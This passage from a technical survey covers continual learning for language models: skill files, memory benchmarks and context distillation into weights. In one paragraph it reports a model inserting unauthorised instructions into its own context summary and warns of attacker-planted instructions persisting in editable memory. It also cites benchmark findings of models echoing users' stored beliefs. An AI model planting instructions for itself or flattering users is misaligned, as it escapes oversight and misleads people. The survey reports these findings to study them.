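The size of the gains is uncertain because Si and colleagues ran each test only once. Without a skill file, GPT-5.1 scored 21.1% in their test but 23.7% when Dou and colleagues tested it, a difference more than half as large as the gain from Ctx2Skill. Still, all three models improved in all four task categories, which would be unlikely by chance.

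### Instructions that improve by trial and error

*Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to the skill of managing a full context. Its system mirrors the context in a file that the model can edit, for example to delete old search results. In one test, KV Store, the model receives batches of 100 keys, each with a random 24-word value, and must later return some of the values. Together, the batches can far exceed the context limit of about 32,000 tokens, so the model has to move them to disk and look them up when needed.

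Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, attempted practice tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 read the transcripts and rewrote Qwen's instructions. The system kept the version that did best on a separate set of tasks. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 83.8% on the tasks used for selection, and from 38.3% to 74.2% on a final set that wasn't used for selection. The final set gives a better estimate of the improvement, because picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate the gain on the tasks used to pick it.

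These figures don't show a model improving itself by 35.9 points, because a much stronger model wrote the instructions. When Claude Opus 5 wrote instructions for itself, it had little to gain because it already scored 94–100% on the suite's four tasks, though some of its instructions reduced the cost. On another task, answering questions about service logs, Qwen's accuracy on the selection tasks rose from 0% to 100%, so it could evidently carry out every step once it had a method. In the Brainfuck experiments, by contrast, written advice hardly helped the weaker agents, because they couldn't build what it described.

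### Separating learning from ability

A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them, so measuring learning requires comparing a system with itself. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each system twice, once carrying its history from one problem to the next and once starting afresh for each problem. This benchmark is separate from CL-bench, despite the similar name.

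In one of its six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes false.

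The normalised gain is

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without the history, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average reward possible. Suppose a system uses 12 queries per question without its history and 6 with it. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50% of the possible improvement.

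The highest gain in the paper was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still covered the same 12 systems, none of which used a newer model, but with slightly revised figures:

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with a notepad the model edits | Gain with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.2% | Claude Code 24.1% |
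| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 15.6% | Mem0 22.4%, Codex 12.0%, ACE 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 8.1% | – |

Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise long histories. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but the revised figures support that only in part. A notepad did worse than the full history for two models and better for the third, and Mem0 beat the full history with GPT-5.4. Many of these differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Keeping the full history is also possible only while it fits in the context, and the task sequences here have 12 to 120 problems.

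Gain is also an imperfect measure, because a system can get a high gain by doing badly without its history. On the database questions, Sonnet's reward often fell to zero when it started without its history, so much of its gain came from avoiding complete failures rather than from steady progress. The maximum reward may also be out of reach for any learner, so a gain of 24% isn't comparable to a score of 24 out of 100.

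### Keeping old lessons and using them elsewhere

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain at the points where a task changes. Performance on the first question after the database migration measures how much useful knowledge the system carried over, and performance on later questions measures how fast it adapts. Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted quickly but carried over almost nothing.

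Repeating old tasks after the system has learned new ones tests retention more directly. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent built on each other only when the process guarded against regressions. The test questions in Ctx2Skill provide the same safeguard on a small scale.

Transfer to related tasks is hard to measure without knowing how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of sequences of coding, research and language tasks. In one kind, later tasks are designed to reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while ordinary sequences don't guarantee any reuse. Memory designs performed about the same on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly on the designed ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes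 made the agent worse. A benchmark can therefore make a good memory look useless if its tasks are unrelated, or more useful than it would be in everyday work if its tasks are built for reuse.

Other results are more encouraging. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents learned from basic tasks and then attempted tasks that combined three to six actions. The earlier experience helped about as much on the longer combinations as on the shorter ones, even when agents without it could barely solve them. *SCLATE* (2026) reports that every memory set-up beat having no memory, for all ten models tested over 30 simulated workdays. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

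### When stored text does harm

Stored lessons can deteriorate as a model rewrites them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares updating a set of lessons after each batch of experience with writing them from all the experience at once. Continuous updating scored 17 to 38 points lower, probably because each rewrite works from earlier summaries, so errors and omissions build up.

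A correct lesson can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong task. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that external memory seems to keep new learning from overwriting what a network already knows, as can happen in training, but that old and new notes then compete for limited space in the context. The difficulty becomes choosing which notes to load. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of this choice in a series of code repairs, keeping the stored skills the same and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. That change determined whether a skill that was useful on some tasks helped or harmed overall performance.

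Chatbots that remember their users have the same problem. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short lists of facts about a user, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some facts came from another part of the user's life and should not have affected the answer, such as struggles at school when the question was medical. In another 200, the model might agree with the user's stored beliefs instead of answering objectively. The median failure rate was 53% in the first group and 97% in the second.

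We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail. The rates do show that the weakness is widespread, since the researchers selected the final cases using models that were not used in the search. A model could avoid all these failures by ignoring its memory, so another 100 cases required it to use a stored fact. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates in the first two groups, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. Avoiding the failures and using helpful memories were only weakly correlated.

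A model can also pass bad instructions to itself through the text it writes. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from OpenAI in which a model inserted unauthorised instructions into a summary of its own context, and these later affected its behaviour. They warn that an editable context is another place where such instructions, or ones planted by an attacker, can persist. Anyone can read a stored file, so this kind of problem is easier to find than a fault in the weights, provided someone checks the file.

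### If someone deletes the file

GPT-4.1 scores 16.5% on CL-bench with its skill files and would fall back to 11.1% without them. That is a reason to say the model itself has learned nothing, but a weaker reason to say the learning wasn't durable, since erasing a model's weights would also destroy whatever they contain. A file can last for years, and another model can use it after the first is retired. The drop in score would show that the system stored what it learned in the files, so it isn't evidence that the system learned nothing.

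A lesson stored in a file does not become part of how the model handles everything else. The system has to recognise when a note is relevant, load it, and use part of a limited context for it every time. The earlier comparison of language models to patients with amnesia still applies. Such a patient can manage well with a good diary, but has to know when to open it and which page to read.

There is weaker evidence that the gains keep growing than that they last. Ctx2Skill achieved 4.8 of its 5.4 points with files from the first round, and later rounds were worth running only because the system could return to an earlier version. *ContinualSkillBench*, which arranges 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in order generally helped, but by amounts that varied widely with the model and the field. A person who has learned a trade usually learns related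 skills more easily. The closest evidence of this for a fixed model with a file is that GPT-3 started better on its fourth and fifth machines, but all the machines were nearly the same.

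## Can the effect of a prompt be trained into the weights?

A skill file helps only while a system keeps loading it into the prompt. Context distillation removes this need by training a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it. This training changes the copy's weights, so the copy is no longer a fixed model.

### A prompted model as the teacher

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They had written a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and it took up much of their models' context of 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning on the conversations would not have had the same effect as the prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns to expect lists of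 this kind and does not begin its next text with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore trained on the prompted model's predictions:

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, called the teacher, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, and $p_\theta$ is the copy in training, called the student. The teacher's probabilities are the target, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The student produced about as little toxic text as the prompted model. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the student was worse.

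*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to specific tasks. The teacher received a task description with four worked examples, and the student received only the bare input. On ten tasks, the student's average score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student thus gained about three quarters of the prompt's benefit with inputs that were 11 times shorter. The teacher could also reason step by step while the student learned to give only the final answer, which the paper tested on eight-digit addition.

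A student can match its teacher in training for the wrong reason. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly choosing the task by the kind of input rather than by the number. When every number appeared with every kind of input, the scores were 70% and 16%. The loss compares student and teacher only on the training inputs, so a student that ignored the numbers could still do well in the first version. Even with well-chosen inputs, the student is unlikely to match the teacher exactly, because one fixed change to the weights can only approximate a prompt's effect across many queries.

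### Training on the student's own answers

In these early versions the student learned from text that somebody else had produced. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, deal with this by having the student write the training text. "On-policy" means that the data comes from the model in training. Each step works as follows:

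1. Give the student an input $x$ without the prompt $c$, and let it write a complete answer $y$.
2. Run the teacher on $c$, $x$ and the student's answer, and record the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Measure how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's at each position, and average over the answer.
4. Adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce that average.

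The loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over inputs and answers, $n$ is the length of the answer, $p_t$ contains the student's probabilities for the token at position $t$, and $q_t$ contains the teacher's. Both depend on the input and on the answer so far, but only $q_t$ depends on the prompt. Because the student's distribution comes first, this is the reverse KL divergence. Askell and colleagues used the forward version, with the teacher's distribution first.

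Take the invented sorting rule, which puts words in order of their last letters with animals at the end, and the input "milk, crab, bread". The student has written "bread", and suppose that only "milk" and "crab" can come next. Without the rule, the student gives "milk" a probability of 0.2 and "crab" 0.8. With the rule in its prompt, the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL divergence for this token is

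$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\approx -0.30+1.66=1.36$$

If training moves the student to 0.5 for each word, the divergence falls to 0.51. It reaches zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Results on notes and instructions

Ye and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of prompt. The first was a set of general lessons that a model wrote down from each of its attempts at 30 problems, without access to the right answers. The second was a system prompt already optimised for answering medical questions or detecting harmful content. In the experiments below, the teacher was an unchanged copy of the model that the student started from.

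| Task and model | No prompt | Prompted | Forward-KL distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, notes (Qwen3-8B) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake game, notes (Qwen3-1.7B) | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban game, notes (Qwen3-4B) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Medical questions, instructions (Llama 3.2 3B) | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
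| Harmful content, instructions (Llama 3.2 3B) | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

In every row, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. A perfect copy of the prompted model would only have matched its score. Ye and colleagues point out that the student also practised on training questions that the prompted model never received. For the mathematics and the games, they also saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the result. The games had only 128 test cases, so the student's advantage over forward-KL distillation in Sokoban is only three games.

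In a later study, *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same code but averaged the last three saved versions instead of choosing the best one. They trained four models on medical questions and four on harmful content. In seven of the eight cases, the student scored below the original model with its prompt. The prompts and the length of training also differed, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other, but a student that outperforms its prompted teacher looks like the exception.

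Distillation can also damage other abilities. Ye and colleagues found that training on the Frozen Lake notes lowered the score on IF-Eval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 67.3 to 65.4 with forward-KL distillation but only to 66.7 with the on-policy method. When they distilled a prompt about harmful content, the on-policy student scored about four points higher on medical questions than the forward-KL student, and about as well as before training. Wang and colleagues found more damage in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B became substantially worse at detecting harmful content as it learned the medical prompt, even though the training was on-policy.

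The result also depends on whether the teacher stays fixed. In Sokoban, the student reached 53.9% with an unchanged teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with its own. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that learning from a teacher with extra information in its prompt could make models trained to reason at length worse on long problems. These models checked their work, backtracked and hedged less often. A teacher that already has useful hints probably has less need to do these things, and the student learns the teacher's confidence without having the hints.

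### Skills transfer more easily than facts

A higher score after distillation does not prove that the student has learned the prompt's content. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) also distilled generic behavioural instructions that contained no task-specific knowledge, and performance still improved. The gains corresponded to how much the instructions reduced the teacher's uncertainty about its next token, so some of the benefit may come from making the student's predictions more certain.

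*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated the two possibilities by using an artificial set of facts and an artificial skill. The facts were random tables that turn two digits into a third, so a model could not work out a missing entry from the others. The skill was calculating several branches of a problem and then combining the results. The student had already learned 20 tables and could apply them in a simple chain. Different teachers had learned five more tables, the branching skill, or both. After on-policy training with the reverse KL divergence, students of the teacher with the branching skill solved 79% of problems with branching structures that were new to them, averaged over four models. Students of the teacher with the extra tables correctly answered only 13% of questions about those tables, and 0.5% when a chain needed several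 of them. Switching to the forward KL divergence restored much of the transfer of facts.

The sorting example suggests one reason. If $p$ is the student's probability for "milk" and $q$ is the teacher's, the slope of each loss with respect to the student's log-odds for "milk" is

$$\text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right), \qquad \text{forward: } p-q$$

With $q=0.9$ and $p=0.2$, the slope is −0.57 for the reverse loss and −0.70 for the forward loss, so both push the student firmly towards "milk". If the student starts with $p=0.001$, the slopes are −0.009 and −0.90. The reverse loss then pushes about a hundred times less strongly than the forward loss, so an answer that the student almost never gives can stay rare.

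Tang and Yang trained their teachers on the extra facts instead of putting the facts in a prompt, so their result is indirect evidence about context distillation. It is still a good reason to test for facts separately when distilling a manual or a customer file.

### Producing the weight change in one pass

Ordinary context distillation needs a new round of training for every document. Doc-to-LoRA, from the company Sakana AI, trains a second network to do the job at once. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, describe a network with 309 million weights that receives the language model's activations for a document and produces a small change to the weights of each layer:

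$$W' = W+\alpha BA$$

$W$ is an existing weight matrix, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that the second network generates. As in LoRA, this keeps the change small. The language model then answers questions with the changed weights and no document in its prompt. For long documents, the second network processes each chunk separately, and the resulting weight changes are added together.

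Training the second network uses the context-distillation loss over about 3.2 million passages, so this is meta-learning with documents as the tasks. This training takes the most computation, but it happens only once. On a sample of SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Gemma 2 2B with Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% of the score it had with the passage in its prompt, and preparing each passage took less than 0.1 seconds. Ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65% and took over ten minutes per passage.

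Charakorn and colleagues also hid a four-digit number in a long filler text. Gemma's accuracy dropped sharply when the text exceeded its context of about 8,000 tokens. With Doc-to-LoRA, accuracy stayed near perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although the training texts had at most 256 tokens. But finding one number is a much easier test than understanding a document. On three sets of questions about longer documents, the method reached about 86%, 48% and 53% of the score achieved by putting the text in the prompt, cut to fit.

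In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained Doc-to-LoRA on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and compared it with their own generator, CLIK. The times and sizes below are for a 2,048-token document. The last column shows the average word-overlap score on six sets of questions, where the model was told to give only the answer.

| Where the document is | Preparation, once | Wait for first token of a later answer | Storage | Score |
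|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, processed every time | – | 185 ms | – | 50.4 |
| In the prompt, activations saved | 182 ms | 3.7 ms | 288 MiB | 50.4 |
| In weights from Doc-to-LoRA | 282 ms | 3.5 ms | 40.5 MiB | 13.6 |
| In weights from CLIK | 427 ms | 3.5 ms | 40.5 MiB | 30.0 |

The speed advantage disappears once a system saves the activations for a document that many questions share. The generated weights then save only memory, and only for longer texts, because they take up as much space as the saved activations for 288 tokens. Storing a 200-word instruction this way would not save memory.

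The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored below the model's average of about 17 without any document, but the score penalises extra words. On SQuAD, its answers included 79% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 90% when the passage was in the prompt. Only 20% of the words it wrote were in the reference answers, compared with 67% with the passage in the prompt. It often had the fact but did not follow the instruction to be brief. The comparison calls for some caution because it comes from a rival method's developers, and Charakorn and colleagues had trained their version partly on questions in the test format.

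Invented facts about fictional entities give a fairer test because the model cannot already know them. The model answered 91% of questions about such facts correctly with the passage in its prompt, compared with 67% when CLIK generated a weight change from the passage and 45% when Doc-to-LoRA did. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the passage 85% of the time with the text in its prompt and 56% of the time with CLIK.

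### A rulebook and three sample questions

Context distillation needs many inputs on which teacher and student can be compared, and a company with a new rulebook may have only a few. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, start from the written material and just three sample questions:

1. A model splits the material into separate rules.
2. It picks a few rules that go together and writes a question to which they would apply, using the samples as a guide.
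3. It goes through all the rules and keeps those that the question really needs.
4. It answers the question with only those rules in its prompt.
5. The student learns to give the same answer with no rules at all.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to calculate the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, which could depend on the customer, the products and a promotional code. Training on the three sample questions alone gave 3% accuracy. Training on 8,000 generated questions, with all 30 rules in the teacher's prompt, gave 30%. Accuracy rose to 36% when the teacher received only the rules that applied to each question, and removing the other rules seems to make the teacher's answers more reliable. The trained student also did better than the original model with every rule in its prompt.

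The method takes little human effort but a lot of computing, because it generates up to 16,000 questions. It also depends on a capable teacher. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4.5% with the rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training. On about 20,000 tokens of basketball regulations, SIEVE roughly matched the prompted model. On translation from Kalamang, it scored 24.5 on chrF, compared with 15.9 without the grammar material. The paper says in one place that this equals the score with the material in the prompt, and in another that it falls short.

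### One document after another

A weight change for one document can make the model worse at other tasks. Charakorn and colleagues had Doc-to-LoRA process the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then tested the model on SQuAD questions without their passages. The model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the document. The damage was smaller in Zhong and colleagues' tests, where the retrained version kept 96% of the model's accuracy on general knowledge.

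The problem grows if a system keeps adding documents to the same weights. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, compared this with storing a separate LoRA adapter for each document. On SQuAD questions, with Qwen2.5-7B, they found:

| Method | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|
| No document | 22.0 |
| All documents distilled into one adapter in turn | 0.0 |
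| One adapter per document, chosen by the system | 46.6 |
| One adapter per document, right one supplied | 57.0 |
| Passages retrieved and put in the prompt | 73.4 |
| Right passage put in the prompt | 85.4 |

Distilling every document into one adapter gave worse results than using no documents. Separate adapters avoided this, but the system had to choose which one to use, much as an agent has to choose which notes to load, and when to use none. With an adapter always active, accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 85% to 72%. Zheng and colleagues switched the adapter off when the model was very uncertain about the first token of its answer, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in a smaller model.

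### When the prompt comes back

If a student model has fully absorbed a prompt, supplying the prompt again should make no difference. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 combinations of model and task, and adding the prompt back lowered accuracy in eight of them. For example, before training, Llama 3.2 3B answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without its system prompt and 73.2% with it. After on-policy distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it.

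This can happen because the training loss compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it, and doesn't constrain what the student does when the prompt is present. The weights have changed, so the old prompt now acts on a different model. But on two of Charakorn and colleagues' sets of long documents, putting the text back slightly improved the answers.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called No-Context Anchoring, which adds a second term to the loss:

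$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{on-policy}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)$$

The new term measures how far the student's predictions with the prompt differ from its own predictions without it. The bar means training treats the predictions without the prompt as a fixed target, and $\beta$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the term. With this term, accuracy in the medical example was 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it.

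Wang and colleagues also report a harm rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong when the prompt returns. The remedy reduced it in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. For the games and mathematics, the rate partly reflects chance, because the model samples its answers and may lose a game it won before even if nothing has changed. The smaller of two Qwen models had a harm rate of 16% in mathematics, although its accuracy was almost identical with and without the prompt. In the medical and harmful-content tests, the model always takes the most probable token, which avoids this sampling effect. But they trained each model only once, so small differences are uncertain.

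Anchoring rests on the assumption that the student answers better without the prompt. That assumption was wrong for a small Qwen model learning Frozen Lake from a larger one. After ordinary distillation, the small model still did better with the prompt, winning 86.5% of games compared with 73.4% without it. Anchoring raised its win rate without the prompt by one percentage point but lowered its win rate with the prompt to 70.1%.
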